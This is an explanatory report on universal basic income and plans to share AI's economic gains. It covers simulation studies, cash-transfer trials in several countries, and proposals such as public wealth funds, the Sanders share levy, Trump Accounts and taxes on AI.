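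A universal basic income would also let some people keep more of what they earn when they take a job, while others would keep less. Economists measure this with the participation tax rate, the share of a person's new earnings that goes on taxes and lost benefits. In the OECD simulation, when one partner in a childless couple takes a job at two-thirds of the average wage and the other does not work, the rate falls by 20 percentage points in Finland and 16 in the United Kingdom. If the other partner already has a job, it rises by 20 points in Finland and 13 in the United Kingdom. The couple would receive both payments whether or not the second partner worked, and would pay tax on everything that partner earned. Browne and Immervoll cite other simulations in which women in couples work less.

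The simulations also hold wages fixed, although a UBI might raise them. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity argues that by giving workers the freedom to quit, a UBI sets a floor for pay even if nobody lives on the payment alone. Some critics fear that employers would instead cut wages, knowing that their staff had other income. In standard models, however, wages fall if workers' alternatives get worse or more people look for work, and a UBI would probably cause neither. Higher wages for the lowest paid would reduce inequality in pre-tax income. This effect would shrink if AI could do the same jobs more cheaply, because employers would have less reason to raise the pay of workers they could replace.

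People who care for relatives without pay would gain too. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low pay in the United States, gives nothing to a woman who has left her job to look after her father. A UBI would pay her the same as everyone else. It would also give money directly to a person whose partner controls the household's bank account. Most inequality statistics would not show this gain, because they are calculated as if couples shared their income equally.

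### Kearney and Mogstad's critique

Kearney and Mogstad argue that a UBI would be extremely expensive and do "very little to reduce inequality". They used a 2018 survey of American households to calculate how much money different plans would send to each fifth of the population. The table gives the results in trillions of dollars a year.

| People by family income | Existing transfers | $10,000 to every adult | $10,000, minus 30 cents for each dollar earned above $10,000 |
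|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Second fifth | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Middle fifth | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Richest fifth | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.49 | 1.38 |

The full UBI costs two and a half times as much as existing transfers but gives the poorest fifth slightly less. The $2.49 trillion is a gross cost. Suppose the government gave every adult $10,000 and took back 30 cents of each dollar earned above $10,000 until people had repaid it, at earnings of about $43,300. The UBI would then be the same as the plan in the last column, with a net cost of $1.38 trillion. Counting the tax removes almost half of the cost, but the poorest fifth would still get no more than they do now if the payment replaced existing transfers. They would gain a great deal if it were added to them. Most existing transfers are Social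 Security benefits, which few supporters of a UBI want to abolish.

Their second objection is that people with the same income can have very different needs. A man who needs a wheelchair and a carer cannot live on what is enough for his healthy neighbour. Governments can use visible signs of need, such as a disability or young children, to pay some people more without giving everyone else a reason to stop working. The economist George Akerlof called these signs tags. A UBI does not use tags unless the government keeps separate benefits for those groups, which adds to the cost.

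Kearney and Mogstad would spend the money on wage subsidies, cash for people who can't work, and the skills of poor children instead of a UBI. They cite evidence that help with childcare benefits disadvantaged children most. When Norway subsidised childcare for everyone, children from low- and middle-income families benefited, but those from richer families did worse. They also expect a UBI to reduce work. In one study they cite, lottery winners earned about $11 less for every extra $100 a year they received. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate from older research that a $12,000 UBI would cut hours worked by 1.6% to 3.3%, without counting the effect of the taxes needed to pay for it. Kearney and Mogstad suspect that the drop would be larger today, especially among less-educated men. Some trials have since tested the effect on work directly.

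This critique is strong when jobs are plentiful but much weaker if AI has removed many of them. A wage subsidy gives nothing to someone nobody will hire, and training helps only if employers still want the skill. Hoynes and Rothstein point out that UBI supporters have conflicting aims. Those who worry about benefit traps want people to work more, while those who expect robots to take the jobs may be glad if people can afford to turn down bad ones. Targeting would also become harder if millions of middle-class workers lost their jobs at once, since a means test might exclude a laid-off accountant because of her savings or her husband's pay.

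### A model in which the next generation loses

Simulations such as the OECD's estimate the immediate effects of a universal basic income. Daruich and Fernández (2020), in *Universal Basic Income*, study its effects over several generations, using a general-equilibrium model, in which wages, interest rates and taxes change as people respond to the policy.

Daruich and Fernández simulated a universal basic income in a model fitted to American data. People in the model receive money from their parents at 16, decide whether to go to college, then work, save and sometimes go years without work. At 28 they have a child and choose how much time and money to put into the child's skills. The simulated policy gives each household $11,000 a year in 2000 prices, about the poverty line for two adults, and raises taxes to pay for it.

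Older people and many poor adults gained, because their schooling was behind them and the payment protected them if they lost their job. Younger people and all later generations lost. Higher taxes reduced the reward for skills, so parents invested less in their children and fewer young people went to college. People also saved less, which left firms with less equipment and lowered wages. Tax revenue then shrank, so tax rates had to rise again. In the long run, output was 12.9% lower. A person who did not know whether she would be born rich or poor would have given up as much as 9% of her consumption to live in a world without the UBI. That figure measures wellbeing, not inequality, and already counts the payment's value as insurance against being poor.

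Other economists found the opposite with similar models. Martín Lopez-Daneri found large gains from a negative income tax, and André Luduvice found long-run gains from a similarly sized UBI. Neither model lets parents affect their children's skills, and Daruich and Fernández attribute more than 40% of their long-run loss to parents' responses. Lopez-Daneri also assumes a fixed interest rate, so lower savings do not make borrowing more expensive for firms. Luduvice pays for his UBI with a consumption tax. When Daruich and Fernández did the same, later generations gained and adults at the time lost, but they show that the gains came from taxing consumption instead of pay, not from the UBI.

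The published version, *Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024), concludes that the losses remain under various ways of financing the payment. In a Stanford Social Innovation Review interview that describes a payment of $8,000 per adult, Daruich said the results do not rule out progressive taxes. He thinks early education for poor children, or cash for people who need it, would reduce inequality better than a UBI.

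Evidence from existing programmes gives some reason to doubt the size of the loss. Hoynes and Rothstein cite research showing that extra money for poor families improves children's health and schooling. The model includes this benefit, since a parent with more cash can spend more on a child, but the higher taxes outweigh it. The result therefore depends heavily on how much parents cut back when taxes rise, which nobody has observed under a permanent, national UBI.

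Daruich and Fernández also tried a version in which automation makes job loss more likely. This widened the disagreement between living adults and later generations, and they conclude that a temporary UBI might be useful for workers who had no time to prepare. In that version, however, the work of college graduates becomes more important to the economy. If AI did most of that work, a child's skills would earn less with or without a UBI, so the loss from weaker skills would matter less. The loss from lower savings could matter more, because machines would produce more of the country's income.

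### When wages are a smaller part of income

If AI lowers the labour share, a UBI funded by taxing pay would lose funding just as more people came to need it. In the country whose income rose from 100 to 150, total pay fell from 60 to 45 and the other 105 went to owners of capital. A 30% tax on pay would raise 18 before the change, enough to fund a UBI worth 18% of national income. Afterwards it would raise only 13.5, or 9% of national income.

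To keep the UBI at 18% of national income, the government would now need to raise 27. It could double the tax on pay to 60%, which would take most from the people whose pay had already fallen. It could instead keep the 30% tax on pay and add a 13% tax on capital income, or replace the tax on pay with a tax of about 26% on capital income.

The next table shows how the last option would affect the country's 100 households if capital were divided as unequally as American share ownership. Each household receives a $27,000 payment and still earns $45,000 from work.

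| Average household income | Before AI | After AI, no UBI | After AI, with a UBI from a 26% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50 households | $60,800 | $47,100 | $73,600 |
| Next 40 households | $71,000 | $73,900 | $93,500 |
| Richest 10 households | $412,000 | $969,000 | $758,400 |

The poorest half goes from a 23% loss to a 21% gain, and the richest ten households still end up with 84% more than they had before AI. A UBI funded by a tax on capital can therefore have very different effects from the budget-neutral swaps in the OECD simulation, because the money comes from income that has just grown and belongs mostly to the rich.

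The table assumes that owners neither move their capital abroad nor save less. If they did either, the tax would raise less than 27. A consumption tax would avoid some of this loss, and Growiec and colleagues cite research that favours one while the labour share is falling. But an owner who reinvests nearly everything pays little consumption tax. If full automation led the economy to put much of its output into more machines, the government would have to tax capital directly.

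### A payment or a stake

The UBI redistributes income but does not change who owns the capital, so in the last column of the table the richest ten households still own 88% of it and the poorest fifty own 1%.

Under universal basic capital, the government might instead put 26% of all capital into a fund that belonged equally to every household. In the first year, each household would receive the same $27,000, and incomes would match those in the table. But the poorest fifty households would now own about 14% of the capital, and the richest ten would own 68%.

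The two policies could later pay different amounts. If capital income doubled over the next few years, the stake would pay $54,000 without any new law. A UBI fixed at $27,000 would stay there until politicians raised it, and Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for increases smaller than the growth in their own income. A law that tied the UBI to capital income would remove this difference for as long as it remained in force. Growiec and colleagues also suspect that owners would find it easier to avoid a yearly tax than to take back shares that already belonged to the public.

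A public stake in AI companies is riskier than a fixed UBI. If the companies' share prices collapsed and their profits disappeared, the dividend could disappear too, while a government could keep paying a fixed UBI from other taxes or by borrowing. A stake also wouldn't cost the current owners less at the start, because taking 26% of a company's shares without compensation is a kind of tax too. Investors who feared that the government would take more might build their next data centre elsewhere. If the government bought the shares instead, it would first have to raise the money.

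The rules would also have to stop people from selling their stakes. A family behind on its rent might sell its share to a richer investor, and after enough sales ownership would be as concentrated as before. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that individuals should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings. But a stake that nobody can sell or borrow against gives a family little more than a yearly cheque, much like a UBI. It would make the family more secure only if the fund's rules stopped a later government from spending the money on something else. The family would also have no say in how the companies behave unless someone voted the shares on its behalf.

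## What happened when people were given cash without conditions?

Most people who received cash without conditions kept working. In the largest careful American trial, they worked slightly less. In Germany and Finland, the change was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and in Kenya, villagers moved from working on other people's farms to running small businesses. But these payments were temporary, small or limited to a few people among millions, so the results are better evidence of how individuals respond to extra money than of what a national UBI would do.

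People with more money can afford more time off, which economists call the income effect. A payment that shrinks as earnings rise also reduces the financial gain from working. Cash might also help some people work by paying for childcare or a car repair. The trials differ in which of these effects they could detect.

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed trial so far is the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study, which Altman helped to fund. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people in northern Illinois and north Texas, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random. They were aged 21 to 40, and their average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

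*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined state employment records, time diaries on a phone app, and surveys that 96% of participants still answered near the end. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.5 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Partners cut their hours by about as much, and household income from other sources fell by about $3,200 a year. Recipients were paid $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so each extra dollar reduced that income by about 28 cents and left the family 72 cents better off.

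The estimated effect on employment has doubled since the trial's results first appeared. In the first version, in July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues estimated that employment fell by 2.0 percentage points and individual income by $1,500 a year. An intermediate version gave 3.9 points and $2,000, and the latest, from January 2026, gives 4.1 points and $1,800. The surveys alone still show a drop in employment of only 2.3 points, but employers' reports to the state show 6.6, and the current figure combines the two. The estimate for hours worked has hardly changed.

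Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work. Recipients did not find better jobs either. Their average wage was 13 cents an hour lower than the comparison group's, a difference that could be due to chance. They were more interested in starting a business, but not clearly more likely to do so. The trial found no significant increase in degrees, although recipients in their twenties may have studied slightly more.

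The money raised people's spending much more than their wealth. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that households spent at least $300 more a month, with some of the largest increases on housing and food. Their assets grew by at most about $2,000 over the three years, while their debts grew by $1,000 to $2,000. The fall in earnings and the rise in recorded spending account for only about $570 of the extra $950 a month, and Vivalt and colleagues think people left much of their spending unreported.

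Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but this gain faded by the second. The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income*, an article sceptical of the policy, quotes the trial's health paper, which found no improvement in physical health and a gain in mental health that was gone by the second year. Some recipients came to see work as more important, according to *New Research*, a page of abstracts by Sarah Miller, one of the economists who ran the trial.

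### Three years of payments in Germany

The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ran the German experiment mentioned earlier, which paid €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. More than two million people applied. The project paid 122 people with money from about 140,000 donors, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, and the papers on its results cover 107 of the recipients. The 1,580 people in the comparison group received only small fees for answering surveys. Everyone in the trial was aged 21 to 40, lived alone at the start and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, and nobody was long-term unemployed.

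*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in employment between recipients and the comparison group in a German trial. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, nearly the same as in the American trial, but with only 107 recipients this could be due to chance. The employment estimate was also imprecise and could not rule out a drop of up to about five percentage points, so the German result does not contradict the American one.

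The payments seem to have led about 3% of recipients to switch to part-time work and a similar share to enter training or education, though neither change is statistically clear. Recipients did not change employers more often, although Bernhard and colleagues had expected them to. They sent fewer job applications and would have accepted a new job at about the same wage as the comparison group.

The trials differ much more on wellbeing. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (2025) that payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to above about two-thirds of people, and improved mental health by 0.31. In a March 2026 update, an index of mental health and wellbeing was still 0.36 higher than in the comparison group 18 months after the last payment, almost the same gap as during the payments.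 Recipients saved about a third of the money and gave away 7% to 8%. They spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and slept longer.

Bohmann and colleagues suggest that Germans gained more because they lived alone and controlled the whole payment. The average American household in the OpenResearch trial had three members, so $12,000 a year came to $4,000 each if they shared it equally. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, which may leave people freer to use the money to change their lives. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. All participants had volunteered for a basic income trial, and those in the comparison group knew they had missed out on the money. Bohmann and colleagues checked whether disappointment could explain the gap and think it unlikely.

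### When cash replaces benefits or shrinks with earnings

Finland's government chose 2,000 people at random from those receiving basic unemployment benefits and paid each of them €560 a month during 2017 and 2018. They could not refuse to take part, so the results were not skewed by who volunteered. The payment replaced a benefit of about the same size, so people without work had about the same income as before. But they kept the €560 if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one.

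The trial therefore tested incentives more than income. For a job paying €2,000 a month, taxes and lost benefits would have taken about €1,310 from the average person in the comparison group, but only €850 from a recipient. Yet in the first year recipients worked only 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and the difference could be due to chance (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*). In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, a statistically significant gain, but a January 2018 reform had tightened the rules for unemployment benefits and affected the two groups differently. Many participants had been out of work for a long time or had little education, so better incentives may not have been enough to get them hired.

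*The Finnish basic income experiment*, a summary from VATT, the government research institute where two of the trial's economists work, points out that the trial improved incentives to work more than any realistic national policy could. The government left income tax unchanged, so recipients kept the payment without paying the higher taxes that a national UBI would need.

A recent trial in Barcelona instead gave low-income families payments that shrank as their earnings rose. *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos, 2025) reports that after two years, recipients were 22% less likely to work than the comparison group. The drop was smaller among families whose payments shrank more slowly. Extra income and weaker incentives to earn both discouraged work in this trial, so the 22% figure doesn't predict the effect of a UBI.

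The American negative income tax experiments had the same two features. The US government ran four between 1968 and 1980, with about 8,700 participants. People worked less, and the drop was larger for women than for men. But Vivalt and colleagues list serious flaws, including errors in the random assignment, many dropouts and participants who misreported their income. A family that hid some of its earnings would have received more money and appeared to work less than it did, so the results may overstate the effect on work. Early analyses also suggested that the payments broke up marriages, but the OpenResearch trial found no such effect.

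### Whole villages in Kenya

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, pays every adult in some Kenyan villages $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in other villages received either the same monthly payment for two years or a single payment of $500 (*Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*). The sample covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, some of which received no money, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*.

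Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*, surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, when all three groups had received about the same amount. Households with the 12-year payment did not work less overall. They spent fewer hours on other people's farms and more in their own businesses, mostly small shops. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their combined income after costs nearly doubled. Wages rose as people became less willing to do farm work for others, while prices did not clearly change.

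The one-off payment had similar effects on business to the long-term payments, and the two-year payments had smaller ones. Stocking a shop takes a lot of money at once, and people who expect ten more years of payments can save or borrow with more confidence than those whose payments will soon stop. Households in all three groups built up savings, livestock and other goods worth between a fifth and two-fifths of what they had received. Depression fell in all three groups, but least among those paid all at once.

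The Kenyan villagers often had a business idea but no money to start it. Most workers in rich countries already have some access to credit, and a new shop there would have to compete with supermarkets, so cash might not lead to the same business boom.

### The Alaska dividend

Alaska pays almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Unlike the trials, the dividend is meant to be permanent and reaches a whole state. It is small, at $1,606 in 2019, and the amount changes from year to year.

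According to Bernhard and colleagues, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that Alaska's dividend had no effect on employment but raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Some Alaskans may have worked less, but this may have been offset by jobs created when others spent the money in shops and restaurants. Using other data, Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found that Alaskans did work somewhat less. By their estimates, a 10% rise in income would reduce men's work by up to 1.5% and married women's by up to 1.8%.

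The table compares the effects on paid work. Each trial's comparison group received little or no extra money, except in Finland, where it stayed on unemployment benefits.

| Programme | Payment | Change in paid work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | 1.3 to 1.5 hours a week less |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for three years | 1.3 hours a week less, possibly due to chance |
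| Finland, first year | €560 a month in place of a similar benefit | 1.5 days a year more, possibly due to chance |
| Kenya, after about two years | $22.50 a month per adult for 12 years | No net change in household hours |
| Alaska | About $1,600 a year, permanent | No change in employment, more part-time work |

### More than a hundred American pilots

American cities and charities have run many smaller pilots, often with federal pandemic money. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 between 2017 and 2025. Together they paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 of the pilots both chose recipients at random and published results on employment.

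On average, these 30 pilots raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but the results range from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver. Half of the pilots paid 151 people or fewer. If half of the people in two groups of 150 would have a job anyway, chance alone could easily produce a ten-point gap. On average, 37% of participants dropped out of the surveys, which would bias the comparison if, for example, people who found work were too busy to answer and this happened more often in one group than in the other.

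Only four pilots paid more than 500 people. Employment fell by 5 percentage points in Compton, California, 4.1 in the OpenResearch trial and 4 in Los Angeles, and hardly changed in Chelsea, Massachusetts. The average fall across the four was 3.2 points, though the Los Angeles pilot lost more than half of its original sample. Chelsea paid about $400 a month for only nine months, which would give few people a reason to leave a job. Payment size also matters. Baby's First Years, a trial in four American cities, gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month for more than six years without clearly changing their employment.

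### Why supporters and critics cite the same trials

Some claims rest on comparing recipients with themselves before and after the payments began. *Guaranteed Income*, by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, reports that employment among recipients in Seattle rose from 37% to 66% during a pilot. But many people who are out of work when a pilot starts would find a job anyway, especially while the economy is recovering from a pandemic. In the German trial, recipients' working week grew by 1.4 hours while the comparison group's grew by 2.8 hours, so looking at recipients alone could give the false impression that the payment made them work more.

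People can accept that the cash reduced work by 1.3 hours a week in the American trial and still disagree about whether that is good news. The drop is small compared with the common fear that people would stop working, but it is disappointing to anyone who hoped that cash would lead to better jobs, new businesses or degrees. Critics can point out that the household's other income fell by 28 cents for each extra dollar of cash, while supporters can reply that the family still had about $8,200 a year more to live on, and more free time.

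Whether free time counts as a benefit or a loss depends partly on values. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues note that economists resist ranking some uses of money above others, while policymakers are often less comfortable with payments that let people work less. If a mother uses the money to drop an evening shift, her family values the free time more than the pay, and other taxpayers lose only the tax on her wages. In the German trial, that tax loss was about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, though the true figure could be zero or about twice as large. On this reasoning, Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes the cost of reduced work as modest. People who think that work is a duty, or that children learn from seeing their parents go to work, would see the reduced hours as a loss even if the family were happier.

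### What no trial has tested

Nobody has tested lifelong payments to everyone, funded by taxes on the same economy, at a time when jobs are scarce. Each of these conditions could change how people respond.

**A payment for life.** A permanent payment might reduce work more than a temporary one. Someone who receives $36,000 over three years knows that she will need a job afterwards, but someone promised $12,000 a year for 50 years, or $600,000 before interest, might retire early or never go back to work after having a child. American lottery winners, who often receive very large sums, earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, according to research that Corinth and Mayhew cite. That is more than three times the individual effect in the OpenResearch trial, where the drop in work also grew over time until the payments neared their end. But a short trial could exaggerate the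 yearly effect if people concentrate their time off in the years when they receive payments. Such a payment might also encourage people to train for a better job, since the money would last until they finished. A permanent payment would have these effects only if people believed that no later government would abolish it.

Giving cash to everyone could affect work differently from giving it to a few people. If one waiter in a city receives $1,000 a month and drops a shift, the restaurant finds someone else, but if every waiter does, restaurants have to raise pay, which would draw some of them back. Recipients' spending could also create jobs, as it may have done in Alaska. Landlords might raise rents, leaving people with less extra money and more need to work. On the other hand, people might work less because time off is more enjoyable when friends are also free and not working carries less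 stigma when many people do it. Trials that pay only a few people in a city can't detect any of these effects. The Kenyan trial can detect some of them because it pays whole villages, but those villages can still buy goods and hire workers from places that receive nothing.

Donors or a national government paid for the trials, so recipients got the money without a matching tax bill. In the five-person country described earlier, the resident on $60,000 paid as much tax as she received. She was no richer, so the income effect would give her no reason to work less, but she kept only 80 cents of each extra dollar she earned. People who paid more than they received might work more to make up the loss, or less because each hour earned them less. The American trials of the 1970s and the Barcelona trial come closest to testing such a tax, because recipients lost part of their benefit as their earnings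 rose, which reduces the reward for work in the same way. People in both worked less. A tax on capital income would not change the reward for work but could reduce saving, as discussed in the debate over taxing AI's gains.

If jobs were scarce, the drop in work among recipients in a trial would overstate the loss to the economy. When one person leaves a job in a town where 50 others want it, somebody else soon fills it, so the total amount of work done in the town hardly falls. Scarcity would also make incentives matter less, because a person cannot respond to a higher reward for work if nobody will hire him. Extra spending could create more jobs than usual if many workers were idle, unless AI and robots did most of the additional work.

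The effect on wellbeing is harder to predict. Bohmann and colleagues think the German recipients benefited from the money partly because they kept their jobs. The same payment might do more for a translator who has just lost all her income, because it would pay her rent. It might do less if she mostly misses the work.

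## How would the plans to share AI gains work?

Most of the plans would give the public shares in AI companies, through a national fund or personal accounts, and pay people from the returns. The others would tax AI and distribute the money. Only Trump Accounts, which invest money for American children, were law in December 2026. At recent company values, even the largest proposed fund would pay each American about $1,000 a year.

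| Plan | Source of the money or shares | Who would hold them | Who would receive money | What it needs | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Company profits above a very high threshold | A trust | People worldwide, poorest first | A binding contract | Proposal |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Gifts of shares, perhaps 1% to 5% of OpenAI | A national fund | American citizens | Probably an act of Congress | Early proposal |
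| President Trump's public stake | Shares in AI companies | Undecided | The American public | Unclear | Idea, no agreed terms reported |
| Sanders bill | Half the shares of large AI firms | A federal fund | Everyone in the United States | An act of Congress | Not passed; lapses in January |
| AI dividend | Taxes on AI companies, or shares in them | The Treasury or a fund | The American public | An act of Congress | Campaign proposal |
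| Trump Accounts | Treasury, families and donors | Each child | The child, as an adult | Already law | In operation |
| Innovation Accounts | Government or philanthropists | Each adult | The account holder | A law, or donors | Proposal |

### Promises and gifts from companies

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The threshold might be 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*. A company that earned $2 trillion and had promised 20% of profits above $1.2 trillion would owe $160 billion, about $20 for each person in the world. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has worked on a trust that would pay out such money, starting with the people who need it most. If the $160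 billion went only to the poorest 800 million people, they would get $200 each.

Signing costs a company little while such profits look unlikely. But the company owes nothing under the clause until it is far richer than any company today, and by then it could fight the contract in court for years. In late 2024 the institute was turning the trust into a separate non-profit organisation.

OpenAI's public wealth fund could start sooner. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, the page introducing the ideas in the company's April 2026 policy paper, calls them "early and exploratory". By July, after more than a year of talks with White House officials, OpenAI had reportedly offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy anything (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Altman wanted every leading AI company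 to do the same, but Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). In October, the technology investor Sarah Cannon still described OpenAI's 5% stake as "reportedly floated" (Cannon, 2026, *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*).

Donald Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". In 2025 he had ordered two departments to plan a national wealth fund, and his government has since taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and other companies, according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured putting AI shares in a wealth fund, while Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted to use them for Trump Accounts (Munis (2026), in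 *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). In *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, Stan (2026) found no clear legal mechanism for the plan.

### Half the shares, by law

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders published the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require large AI companies to hand over half of their shares as a tax. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. A company that also does other business, as Google does, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that part would owe the tax.

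Each company would pay by creating new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. An investor who owned ten shares would still have ten, but they would be 5% of the company instead of 10%. Because the company would pay no cash, even a company making a loss could pay. The government would receive the same proportion of every class of share, including those with extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

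Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists that congressional leaders supply, and no more than four could belong to one party. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value, minus running costs, on payments to the public and on things like health care, education and housing. It would have to vote for the money every year and decide how much went out as cheques.

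The levy would fall mainly on rich people. If AI shares are distributed like other company shares, $51 of every $100 the levy takes from American households would come from the richest 1% and 60 cents from the bottom half. The bottom half would receive roughly half of any equal dividend. This comparison leaves out foreign investors and pension savers, who would also lose.

Nobody knows whether the courts would accept the tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, among the states by population, which would be unworkable for AI shares. Sanders drafted his tax as an excise on AI activity, probably partly to avoid this rule. Supporters at the LPE Project cite a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The ruling supports taking payment in something other than cash, but the rule on direct taxes binds Congress,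 not the states, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Sanders's tax is a direct tax.

Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and Munis reported that it had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. The bill's central idea has more support than this suggests. Most Americans surveyed by Verasight backed a half stake, and Altman told Sanders that the public should own shares in AI companies, though not 50%.

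### Accounts in people's own names

Trump Accounts are investment accounts for American children. The Treasury opened about 70 million of them automatically, according to *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children* (Cirrone, 2026), but a parent or guardian must claim an account before the child can benefit. The government puts $1,000 into the accounts of children born from 2025 to 2028. Older children get no government seed money, though families, employers and donors can contribute.

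By late November the accounts held more than $9 billion, including over $1 billion from relatives and friends (Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026)). That averages about $130 for each of the 70 million accounts. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Musk will add two SpaceX shares to every active account, according to Revell's *Trump Accounts explained* (2026). None of the other plans has come as close to delivering AI company shares to millions of people, but most of SpaceX's business is unrelated to AI, and children whose parents never claim an account would miss out.

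The accounts spread ownership but may not make it much more equal. If $1,000 grows by 7% a year, it will be worth about $3,400 after 18 years. If a family also adds $1,000 every year, the account will hold about $37,000. Neither sum replaces a salary, and adults who lose their jobs to AI in the meantime get nothing from them.

Cannon's Innovation Accounts would extend the idea to adults. The government or philanthropists would put $1,000 or $5,000 per person into a fund that tracks technology shares, and people could withdraw their gains every couple of years. Giving $1,000 to every adult would cost about $270 billion, or $190 billion if households with more than $500,000 of wealth were excluded. She also suggests limiting the accounts to workers in industries where unemployment has risen to one and a half times its ten-year average. A pilot with a million accounts of $5,000 would cost $5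 billion, which private donors could pay without waiting for Congress.

Cannon calculates that $1,000 invested in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, gained $5,727 over the past decade, a return of 21% a year. She warns that returns this high may not continue. At 7% a year, the gain would be $967.

Technology shares can still be useful insurance. If AI succeeds and puts a translator out of work, the shares will probably have risen when she needs them. But if she loses her job because an AI boom collapses, she may have to sell them at their lowest price.

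### Taxes that pay for a dividend

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed an AI dividend, but only Congress could create a federal one. The money could come from a public fund or from a tax, which wouldn't require the government to own anything. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's April paper also recommended corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes on top earners.

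Other taxes would apply to the use of AI. Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, so a government could tax each token sold. It could also tax compute, the processing that chips do, for example by charging for each hour a chip runs. Both taxes would raise money even from companies with no profits, but they would make AI more expensive for users such as hospitals that read scans with it.

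Falling AI prices create a problem for a tax on tokens. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 but doubles a price of $1. A tax set as a percentage of sales avoids this, but it raises less per token as prices fall. A 10% sales tax would need $3.4 trillion of taxable AI sales a year to give every American $1,000, which is more than a tenth of US GDP. Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI models to matter less over time, as income moves from software to chips and robots. A tax on compute would therefore stay useful for longer, but it would discourage companies from building the chips and data centres that abundance depends on.

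Neither kind of tax seems to have got far in Congress. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, call his share levy the first AI tax in history.

### What the funds would pay each person

The table assumes that a fund pays out 5% of its value every year, as Sanders proposes, and divides the money among 342 million Americans. Every $1 trillion in the fund would then pay each person about $146 a year. Sanders values half of the large AI companies at $7 trillion, so all of their shares would be worth $14 trillion.

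| Shares the public owns | Value | Yearly payout | Per American per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |
| 5% each of OpenAI and Anthropic at $1 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | $15 |
| 5% of all the companies in the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 50% of all the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |

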